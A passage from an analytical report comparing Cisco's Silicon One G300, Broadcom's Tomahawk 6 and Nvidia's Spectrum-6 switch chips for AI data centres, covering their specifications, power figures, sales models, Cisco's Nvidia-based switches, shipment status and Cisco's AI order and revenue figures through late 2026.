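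Switch makers have begun to use the chip this way. NAND Research's *HPE AI Networking* describes HPE's QFX5252, which holds two Tomahawk 6 chips and connects the GPUs in AMD's Helios rack. The switch carries UALink, an industry standard meant to rival Nvidia's NVLink, over Ethernet. Cooney (2026) reported in *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* that Arista published designs for Ethernet inside the rack in October 2026 and named AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm as partners.

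Broadcom also has chips for related networking jobs. At a supercomputing conference in November 2026, it showed Tomahawk 6 alongside Tomahawk Ultra, Jericho 4 and an 800 Gbps NIC called Thor Ultra, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom's Open Ethernet Fabric*. Jericho 4, the counterpart of Cisco's P200, has deep buffers for links between data centers. Thor Ultra gives Broadcom its own NIC, while Cisco had to get NICs from AMD and Nvidia for its tests.

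### Spectrum-6 and the parts that come with it

Nvidia's Spectrum-X combines Ethernet switches, NICs and software. Its current switch chip, Spectrum-6, belongs to the Vera Rubin platform, which also includes Nvidia's new processors. NVLink 6 connects the GPUs within a rack. ConnectX-9 NICs link the racks to Spectrum-6 switches, and the BlueField-4 processor takes over networking and security work from the servers.

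In July 2026, Nvidia said that Spectrum-6 was "arriving" in large AI data centers and named CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla as early adopters. Nebius said it had already brought in the switches, but Nvidia gave no date for volume production. *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets the launch as an attempt to secure control of the network layer in the largest data centers.

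Nvidia mainly argues that because it designs both the NICs and the switches, it can tune and test them together before a customer installs them. With a Cisco or Broadcom switch, the customer, the switch builder or a partnership with a NIC maker has to do that work.

The combination is less closed than that argument may suggest. Nvidia supports standard Ethernet and open operating systems, and OpenAI and Microsoft ran their own method, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), on Nvidia switches with fixed routes. Nvidia's NICs also work with other makers' switches. Cisco (2025) describes how Nvidia's BlueField-3 NICs put packets back in order after a Cisco switch sprays them over several links. A buyer can use the NICs without Nvidia's switches, but then has less assurance that the switches and NICs have been tuned to balance load together.

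Nvidia also sells InfiniBand, which many supercomputing labs may still prefer for scale-out networks, according to Morgan (2026) in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*. Nvidia's networking rack for Vera Rubin can hold either Spectrum-X or Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches, according to Newsom in *NVIDIA Spectrum-6 SPX*. Customers can therefore move from InfiniBand to Ethernet without leaving Nvidia, so Cisco and Broadcom gain only if those customers change supplier.

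Nvidia says that splitting the network into planes reduces the number of switches by a factor of 1.7. This matches the usual saving from removing a third layer of switches, which lowers the number of switch ports per GPU from five to three. Any 102.4 Tbps switch can achieve the same saving if the NICs can spread their traffic over several planes.

Nvidia also claims that Spectrum-X delivers up to 1.6 times the performance of "off-the-shelf Ethernet", but doesn't describe the baseline. In Cisco's 2023 test, jobs on ordinary Ethernet took 1.6 times as long as jobs on a network that sprayed packets. The two numbers may come from similar comparisons. If so, Nvidia's figure measures the benefit of spraying packets instead of sending them along fixed paths, and is not a reason to prefer Spectrum-X to another network that sprays well.

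### What Nvidia's switches draw

Nvidia publishes power figures for its switches, which makes it possible to check some of the estimates for Cisco's. These are the typical values in NVIDIA's hardware manual:

| Switch | Chips | Cooling | Optics | Typical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN6600 | 1 | air | retimed modules | 3.94 kW |
| SN6600-LD | 1 | liquid | retimed modules | 3.30 kW |
| SN6810-LD | 1 | liquid | co-packaged | 1.96 kW |
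| SN6800-LD | 4 | liquid | co-packaged | 8.3 kW |

With the same kind of optics, the liquid-cooled switch draws 16 percent less power than the air-cooled one. Part of that difference is probably due to power conversion rather than cooling, because the air-cooled model loses some energy converting alternating current itself, while the liquid-cooled model takes direct current from the rack. The comparison supports the conclusion that most of Cisco's "nearly 70 percent" comes from replacing six switches with one.

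Co-packaged optics save another 1.34 kilowatts, or about 21 watts for each of the 64 modules. That matches the difference between the 30 watts Nvidia gives for a pluggable interface and the 9 watts it gives for a co-packaged one. At 30 watts each, the 64 modules draw 1.92 kilowatts, or 58 percent of the liquid-cooled switch's total, close to the 60 percent implied by Cisco's figures for linear optics. Nvidia's claim of five times better power efficiency for its photonic switches fits less well, since 30 watts is only 3.3 times 9.

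The SN6800-LD has a capacity of 409.6 Tbps, but it behaves like four separate switches in one case. Its four chips have 2,048 lanes in total, and the switch's 2,048 external 200 Gbps ports use all of them, which leaves none to connect the chips to each other. The switch also re-sorts the fibers internally. Each front connector carries four lanes, and Nvidia probably sends one to each chip. An 800 Gbps NIC could then reach four planes through one connector, without separate shuffle boxes.

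### The three chips compared

Nvidia's manual for Spectrum-6 gives two buffer sizes. The lower one, 160 megabytes, appears in the introduction and is probably left over from an older product. Cisco's *Data Center Networking for the AI Era* (2026) lists the same size for a switch with the earlier Spectrum-4 chip.

For the G300's delivery status, AiSeek's *Cisco Advances High-Speed Data Center Silicon to 102.4T* (2026) reports that customers could get samples by mid-October.

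| | Cisco G300 | Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | Nvidia Spectrum-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 102.4 Tbps | 102.4 Tbps | 102.4 Tbps |
| Lanes | 512 of 200 Gbps | 512 of 200 Gbps or 1,024 of 100 Gbps | 512 of 200 Gbps |
| Packet buffer | 252 MB, shared | 267 MB, shared | probably 256 MB, shared |
| Path selection | by packet or flowlet, using reports from other switches | local and global load balancing | by packet in the switch; Nvidia NICs divide traffic among planes |
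| New packet programs | yes, in P4 | no language disclosed | no language disclosed |
| Optics | pluggable | pluggable or co-packaged | pluggable or co-packaged |
| Power | not disclosed | not disclosed | 1.96 to 3.94 kW for a one-chip switch |
| Delivery | samples by October 2026 | samples June 2025, volume March 2026 | first customers July 2026, volume date not disclosed |
| Sold as | bare chip, white box or Cisco switch | chip for other builders | Nvidia's or a partner's switch, designed to go with its NICs and GPUs |

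IEEE ComSoc argues that, now that bandwidth is equal, suppliers compete on how consistently the slowest packets arrive during collective operations. But none of the three companies has published a test of all three chips with the same GPUs, NICs and traffic, so buyers have to run their own.

### Three ways to sell a network

Broadcom sells the chip and leaves the rest of the switch to others. A customer can ask several builders for bids, change the operating system and keep the optics. But several companies share responsibility, so when packets disappear, the operator may have to find out whether the chip, the switch software, the module or the NIC is at fault before anyone will fix it.

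Nvidia sells the network as part of a complete AI system. It can treat the switch as a way to make its GPUs more productive, because customers who get more work out of each GPU have more reason to buy them. Selling the whole system also gives Nvidia influence over parts of the data center where other suppliers could otherwise compete. But Nvidia also sells through partners. The *PowerSwitch SN6800-LD Spec Sheet* shows that Dell offers the same Spectrum-6 models under its own brand.

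Cisco designs the chip, as Broadcom does, and also sells it inside finished switches with software, optics and support, as Broadcom's customers do. This gives Cisco more to sell, but it narrows the market for the chip on its own, because Arista or HPE would have to buy a central component from a direct competitor. The most likely buyers are therefore hyperscalers that design switches for their own use.

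Those hyperscalers have the skills to use bare chips. *Inside the Secretive AWS Networking Lab* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a lab where Amazon's cloud division works on everything from small management switches to 102.4 Tbps models. Broadcom offers such a company the longest record of volume supply and the widest choice of manufacturers. Cisco offers a second source and a chip whose packet handling the customer can reprogram. Nvidia's tuned combination is worth less to a company that writes its own network software, yet Microsoft, which also uses Broadcom switches, is among the first Spectrum-6 customers. Cisco can therefore win orders from a hyperscaler without completely displacing either rival.

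A neocloud has fewer network engineers and usually needs to start renting out its GPUs quickly. Cisco assumes that each GPU brings in $22,000 a year, so a cluster of 8,192 GPUs earns about $3.5 million a week. Cisco's simulated network for that cluster has 96 switches, which would cost $3.8 million before optics at the $40,000 per switch assumed in the *Multi-Plane HyperX* cost study. Finishing a month earlier is therefore worth far more than a discount on the switches. This favors Nvidia's tested designs and any supplier that can copy them closely.

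Enterprises usually build smaller clusters. A network for 1,024 GPUs with 400 Gbps links needs only 12 switches with a 102.4 Tbps chip, eight as leaves and four as spines. With so few switches, an enterprise gains little from a better chip. It gains more from software its staff already know and from having one company to call when something breaks. Cisco is strong here, but so are Arista, HPE and Dell, which can offer Broadcom or Nvidia chips with their own support.

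### Why Cisco also sells switches with Nvidia chips

Cisco's customers can choose a 102.4 Tbps switch with either the G300 or Nvidia's Spectrum-6. The Nvidia-based models belong to the N9100 series, which Cisco launched in October 2025 after announcing its plan for such switches that February. The first model used Spectrum-4 and had 64 ports of 800 Gbps. Cisco later added the N9164F-NS6, a fully liquid-cooled 102.4 Tbps switch with Spectrum-6.

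The reason is that Nvidia approves complete designs. Nvidia publishes a reference architecture for its cloud partners, the companies that rent out Nvidia GPUs. It specifies which servers, NICs and switches to combine and how to connect them. A neocloud that follows it gets a design Nvidia has tested, and can assure customers that the cluster meets Nvidia's standard. The Cisco FAQ for the N9100 lists neoclouds and government-controlled clouds as the main buyers.

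Cisco calls its approach "silicon diversity" and offers two designs for clusters of 1,000 to 32,000 GPUs. One uses Silicon One switches, and the other uses N9100 switches and complies with Nvidia's architecture. Both can run NX-OS or SONiC under the same Nexus One management software. Will Eatherton, Cisco's head of networking engineering, says Cisco puts its own software or SONiC on Nvidia's switch chips (Albertson, 2026, *Rack-scale AI*).

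On 25 August 2026 Cisco extended the partnership's joint product, the Secure AI Factory, to whole racks of GPUs (Cisco, 2026). Supermicro supplies the servers, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. According to the accompanying FAQ (Cisco, 2026), such racks can exceed 200 kilowatts, and liquid-cooled Cisco switches can work alongside them. Customers could order the systems from October. Cisco takes the first support call, and each supplier then repairs its own parts. Cisco also offers a service that checks an installed cluster against the reference design, which it says shortens deployment and testing from months to weeks.

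In the design that complies with Nvidia's cloud architecture, Silicon One switches run the front end, and Nvidia's chips run the back end, where the GPUs exchange their results. Cisco describes itself as the first Nvidia partner to get its own chips into such a design, but those chips run the less demanding half. The G300's buffer, path selection and fault reports matter most in the back end, where Cisco sells Nvidia's chip instead.

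The arrangement still makes commercial sense for Cisco. If a neocloud has already decided to follow Nvidia's design, Cisco can't sell it the G300 for the back-end network, but it can still supply the switch, software and support. Nvidia gains a large sales network and a supplier that many enterprises already use. Cisco gives up some of the profit on the chip and some control over the product, because it depends on a competitor for the chip.

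It also shows the limits of the G300's market. Lund argued for open networking on the assumption that customers would mix AI processors from different makers. A customer who buys only Nvidia's processors and wants Nvidia's approval for the complete cloud design benefits less from that openness. Cisco's other architecture, which uses Silicon One in both halves of the network, is for customers who don't need that approval.

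### Smaller chipmakers and the next doubling

Marvell is the other established company with a 102.4 Tbps switch chip. Its Teralynx T100, which Morgan described in July 2026, gives hyperscalers another merchant alternative to Broadcom. Marvell had also planned switches built specifically for UALink, but *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 4 December that the company had canceled them and would carry UALink traffic over Ethernet instead. That decision strengthens Ethernet's position inside the rack, where Broadcom already has customers and Cisco has yet to show a finished G300 product.

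Xsight Labs competes on a much smaller scale. It raised $300 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Its X2 switch chip is programmable like the G300, but its 128 lanes of 100 Gbps give it an eighth of the G300's capacity. The X2 can suit small clusters and the edges of larger ones. Xsight is working on a new generation with Ultra Ethernet support and plans to use some of the new funding to supply larger customers.

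As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced a 204.8 Tbps switch chip. HPE's QFX5252 reaches that total with two Tomahawk 6 chips, and Nvidia's SN6800-LD reaches 409.6 Tbps with four Spectrum-6 chips. The Next Platform was already anticipating 204.8 and 409.6 Tbps chips when Tomahawk 6 launched. The most direct way to reach 204.8 Tbps on one chip is to keep 512 lanes and run each at 400 Gbps. Broadcom is developing co-packaged optics for 400 Gbps lanes, and Cisco and Nvidia designed their new pluggable module format, USFP, for them.

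## What has shipped and what Cisco has sold

Cisco began delivering G300 switches in the autumn of 2026, but by early December it appears not to have named any buyers. Its sales to AI data centers grew several times over during the same period, but most of that growth came from optics and older chips, so the totals show very little about the G300.

### Finished switches and sample chips

Cisco announced the first deliveries on 12 October 2026 at the Open Compute Project's annual summit, meeting the target it had set in February. News reports disagreed about what it was delivering. Narcisi wrote that the first systems with the G300 were "now shipping to customers". *Cisco представила чип-коммутатор Silicon One G302 с пропускной способностью 51,2 Тбит/с* (2026), on the Russian trade site ServerNews, described trial shipments of the chip. Wheatley wrote that the chip was shipping at volume.

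The first two reports probably describe different products. AiSeek, summarizing Cisco's announcement, reports that Cisco had delivered initial systems to buyers and had made the bare chip available for sampling. A company that buys the chip alone has to mount a sample on a prototype board, adapt its operating system and test the signals on all 512 lanes before it can order in quantity. Cisco's engineers did that work for the N9000 and 8000 machines, so Cisco could sell finished switches while outside builders were still testing samples.

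The other three accounts do not support Wheatley's "at volume". Customers often test the first systems in a laboratory, and a hyperscaler may do so for months before putting any into a working cluster.

Broadcom took about nine months to go from the first Tomahawk 6 samples to volume production. If Cisco began sampling in October and takes as long, outside builders could buy the G300 in volume from about July 2027. Cisco may be quicker, because its own switches already use the chip and it may have given some customers samples before the announcement.

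| Product | Status in autumn 2026 | Named customers |
|---|---|---|
| G300 switches | first systems shipping | none |
| G300 bare chip | samples | none |
| P200 systems | in production use | Microsoft, Alibaba |
| G302 chip | due before the end of 2026 | none |
| 8001 management switches | due in the second quarter of 2027 | none |

### Customers for the other chips

Cisco's best-known AI networking customers bought the P200, its routing chip for links between data centers. When Cisco launched it in October 2025, the cloud units of Microsoft and Alibaba had already signed up to buy it, according to Stocktwits' *Cisco Launches New Networking Chip To Connect Multiple Data Centers*. AiSeek reports that a year later Microsoft was running production hardware built around the P200 and Alibaba had deployed it at scale in a router called Quantum Cat.

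Cisco described its P200 machines as the first 51.2 Tbps systems in production at leading hyperscalers. Cisco had already announced a 51.2 Tbps switch chip, the G200, in 2023, so the claim is hard to believe unless it covers only routers with deep buffers.

The P200's history gives a rough idea of how long the G300 may take to reach production use. The P200 had two committed buyers at launch, but Cisco could not announce production use until about a year later. A similar wait after the first G300 shipments would last until autumn 2027. The P200 deployments are weaker evidence that the same companies will choose the G300, because Microsoft already connects its GPUs through switches with Broadcom and Nvidia chips.

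HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, buys Cisco equipment for networks inside the data center. Cisco (2026) announced on 31 August that HUMAIN's cluster of AMD MI355X GPUs, connected by Silicon One equipment, was live and serving customers. Cisco reported the first G300 deliveries six weeks later, so the cluster most likely uses an earlier chip such as the G200. However, Cisco's case for open networks depends on customers like HUMAIN that buy AMD's GPUs.

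### Orders are well ahead of revenue

Cisco publishes both orders and revenue for its AI business with hyperscalers. An order counts as revenue only once Cisco has delivered it and can record the sale, which may be several quarters later. Cisco's fiscal year ends in late July, so fiscal 2026 ended on 25 July 2026.

| When Cisco gave the figure | Period | Hyperscaler AI orders | Hyperscaler AI revenue |
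|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | fiscal 2025, result | over $2 billion | – |
| February 2026 | fiscal 2026, forecast | over $5 billion | over $3 billion |
| August 2026 | fiscal 2026, result | $9.3 billion | about $4 billion |
| August 2026 | fiscal 2027, forecast | – | $7.5 billion |
| November 2026 | fiscal 2027, forecast | – | $9 billion |

The fiscal 2025 figure comes from CRN Asia's *Cisco CEO*, which reports that it was more than double Cisco's original target of $1 billion. The February forecasts come from MarketBeat's *Cisco Systems Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and the fiscal 2026 order total comes from Nordqvist (2026), *Cisco revenue rises 18% as hyperscaler AI orders reach $9.3 billion*.

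Orders therefore grew about four and a half times in a year. Hyperscalers ordered $4.0 billion in the last quarter, 43 percent of the year's total and about five times as much as in the same quarter of fiscal 2025. They ordered $2.1 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $3.2 billion for the first and third together.

The gap between orders and revenue also helps explain Cisco's $9 billion forecast for fiscal 2027. Cisco took $9.3 billion in orders and recorded about $4 billion in revenue, so at least $5.3 billion of those orders remained to be delivered, unless customers canceled some. If Cisco delivers all of that within the year, it will reach 59 percent of the forecast. The forecast looks achievable on these numbers if components arrive on time and customers' buildings are ready for the equipment.

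In November, Cisco also reported results for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on 24 October. Networking revenue was $11.13 billion, 43 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges* (Narcisi, 2026). Cisco attributed the increase of about $3.35 billion both to AI infrastructure and to customers replacing older networks.

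By a rough calculation, AI sales to hyperscalers explain about 37 percent of the increase. Spread evenly over the year, $9 billion is $2.25 billion per quarter, which is $1.25 billion more than the fiscal 2026 average of about $1 billion. Even if Cisco had sold no AI equipment to hyperscalers a year earlier, the share would be only 67 percent. Offices, telecom operators and higher prices must account for the rest.

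Orders for networking products rose 40 percent in the quarter to July, according to Fierce Network's *Cisco’s AI bet pays off with record Q4, $4B order haul*, but only 28 percent in the quarter to October. The 43 percent jump in networking revenue partly reflects orders that customers placed months earlier.

### How little of this can be the G300

Nearly all of this money predates the G300. The first two quarters of fiscal 2026 ended before Cisco launched the chip, and all four quarters of the year ended before Cisco announced that the first systems were shipping. The October quarter closed 12 days after that announcement, so it probably includes a few weeks of early deliveries at most. G300 switches could first matter in the quarter that ends in January 2027.

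On the earnings call the day after the launch, chief executive Chuck Robbins said that Cisco's forecast of $5 billion in AI orders excluded recently introduced products, according to Barchart's *5 must read analyst questions from Cisco’s Q4 earnings call*. Orders for the year exceeded that forecast by $4.3 billion. Some of the surplus may be for the G300, since hyperscalers often order new equipment well before it ships. But they may equally have bought more G200 and P200 systems than Cisco expected, and the published totals don't separate G300 orders from orders for those systems.

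On the same call, Cisco announced that it had shipped a million Silicon One chips. That total covers the whole family since 2019, including the routing chips.

Optics make the figures even harder to interpret. Robbins said most of the AI demand at the time was split between systems and optics. Optical modules follow common standards, so a hyperscaler can plug Cisco's into a switch with a Broadcom chip. Cisco's AI orders can therefore rise even when the hyperscaler buys its switches from another company.

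Sales to smaller AI customers raise a similar problem. In the quarter to July, Cisco took more than $400 million in AI orders from neoclouds, governments and enterprises, which it counts separately from hyperscaler orders. Some of these buyers may have chosen Cisco's Nvidia-based N9100 switches. The first of those was on general sale by the spring.

Cisco could win several of the world's largest clusters with the G300, or none, and still come close to its $9 billion annual forecast. A network for 128,000 GPUs at 800 Gbps each, split into four planes, needs 3,000 G300 switches. At $40,000 per switch, the price assumed in the *Multi-Plane HyperX* study, they would cost $120 million before optics, or 1.3 percent of that forecast.

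Robbins also said in August that AI traffic between data centers is roughly 14 times what traditional links between them might have carried, and that telecom operators are building networks to prepare for it. Telecom orders grew 30 percent that quarter, after 9 percent in the one before. This demand is for long-distance equipment, where Cisco sells the P200 and coherent optics rather than the G300.

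### Beside Nvidia, Arista and Broadcom

Nvidia had overtaken Cisco in networking revenue before the G300 launch. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia reported $8.2 billion from networking. Cisco's entire networking business, including office switches, Wi-Fi and telecom routers, brought in about $7.8 billion in nearly the same three months. Nvidia's total includes NVLink and InfiniBand, so it overstates Nvidia's lead in Ethernet. Almost all of Nvidia's networking revenue came from AI and other high-performance computing, while hyperscaler AI revenue was then a small part of Cisco's networking sales.

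Arista, whose products are closer to Cisco's, had total revenue of about $2.3 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Cisco's forecast for fiscal 2027 works out to about the same amount per quarter from hyperscaler AI equipment alone. Arista has grown since then, so that amount would not match its revenue today, but it would make Cisco's AI business the size of an established networking company.

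Broadcom's revenue is the hardest to compare. The company reported $6.5 billion in AI chip revenue for the quarter that ended in early November 2025, which includes both switch chips and the custom AI processors it makes for large customers. When Arista sells a switch with a Tomahawk chip, Broadcom records the price of the chip and Arista records the price of the whole switch, so adding up the revenue of all four companies would count some chips twice.

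Market shares based on switch sales can also understate the G300's sales. If a hyperscaler bought bare G300 chips and had a contract manufacturer build the switches, a ranking by switch brand would count them under the manufacturer or with other unbranded switches. Cisco's share could stay flat even as the G300 gained share against rival chips. Counting ports by chip supplier would better show how the G300 is doing against Tomahawk 6 and Spectrum-6.

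### A few very large buyers

Hyperscalers placed about 90% of Cisco's AI orders in the quarter to July. Because so few customers place most of the orders, Cisco can have a very good quarter followed by a poor one without any change in its market position. In February, chief financial officer Mark Patterson named the timing of hyperscaler orders as one reason results vary from quarter to quarter.

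Losing one hyperscaler customer would do limited harm to Cisco as a whole. Robbins put the $9 billion at 12 percent of expected revenue, which implies a total of about $75 billion. If six hyperscalers bought equal amounts and one stopped, Cisco would lose $1.5 billion, or 2 percent of its revenue. The AI business would lose a sixth of its sales, and the team that designs the G300's successor would find it harder to justify its budget.

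Cisco's open approach also makes these customers easier to lose. A hyperscaler that runs SONiC on a Cisco switch can move much of its software to a switch with a Broadcom chip. This freedom helped Cisco become a second supplier, and it gives the customer a strong bargaining position on the next order.

### Memory prices and margins

Cisco's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell by about 1.2 percentage points in the quarter before the launch. The main cause was memory prices, according to MarketBeat's summary of the February call. On revenue of $15.3 billion, the decline amounted to about $180 million.

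By May, Cisco was responding by changing its prices, using designs that need less memory, and tightening control of its supply chain. Management said these steps were helping to stabilize margins, according to MarketBeat's *Cisco Systems Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, though some pressure remained. Higher prices also raise revenue even if Cisco sells no more switches, which is another reason to treat the growth figures with care.

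High memory prices should affect the G300 less than the P200, because the G300 does not use high-bandwidth memory, a type that AI processors also use in large amounts. A G300 switch still needs ordinary memory for its control processor.

Cisco's operating margin, which also subtracts costs such as research and sales staff, has held up better than its gross margin. It reached a record 37.8 percent, excluding certain items, in the October quarter, as sales grew faster than those other costs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cisco Q1 2027* (2026). Cisco is also moving staff and money toward chips, optics, security and AI, a restructuring it expects to cost up to $1 billion before tax over fiscal 2026 and 2027.

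### Whether the building boom will last

Investors' largest worry in November was that companies would build fewer data centers. *Cisco beats expectations, lifts guidance and forecasts AI infrastructure revenue to double* (Wheatley, 2026) links this worry to the Democratic victory in the US midterm elections and to rising borrowing costs, since debt pays for many of the projects. Cisco's shares barely moved after its results, although revenue and earnings per share beat analysts' estimates. The shares had already gained 32 percent since the start of the year, compared with 9 percent for the Nasdaq index, so investors had probably expected good news.

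Robbins replied that the industry is in the "very early stages of a multiyear network supercycle". He had rejected a similar concern in August, when analysts asked whether growth had peaked. *Cisco Q4 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he pointed to AI infrastructure, to companies replacing equipment for better security after Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and to preparations for quantum computers. Customers are also replacing their office switches, routers and wireless equipment at the same time, which Robbins called a first.

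These are reasonable grounds for confidence in Cisco, but most don't apply to the G300. A bank replacing its office switches has no use for a 102.4 Tbps chip. Demand for the G300 depends almost entirely on operators building new AI clusters or rebuilding the networks of existing ones.

The undelivered orders offer some protection, since Cisco would still have more than $5 billion of AI equipment to deliver from its fiscal 2026 orders even if hyperscalers placed no new ones. But customers can postpone deliveries when a building is late, and orders for older chips don't add to G300 production. Cisco is likely to need its first large G300 orders in 2027, so a slowdown that year would reduce demand just as production was increasing. Broadcom would already have Tomahawk 6 in volume production by then.
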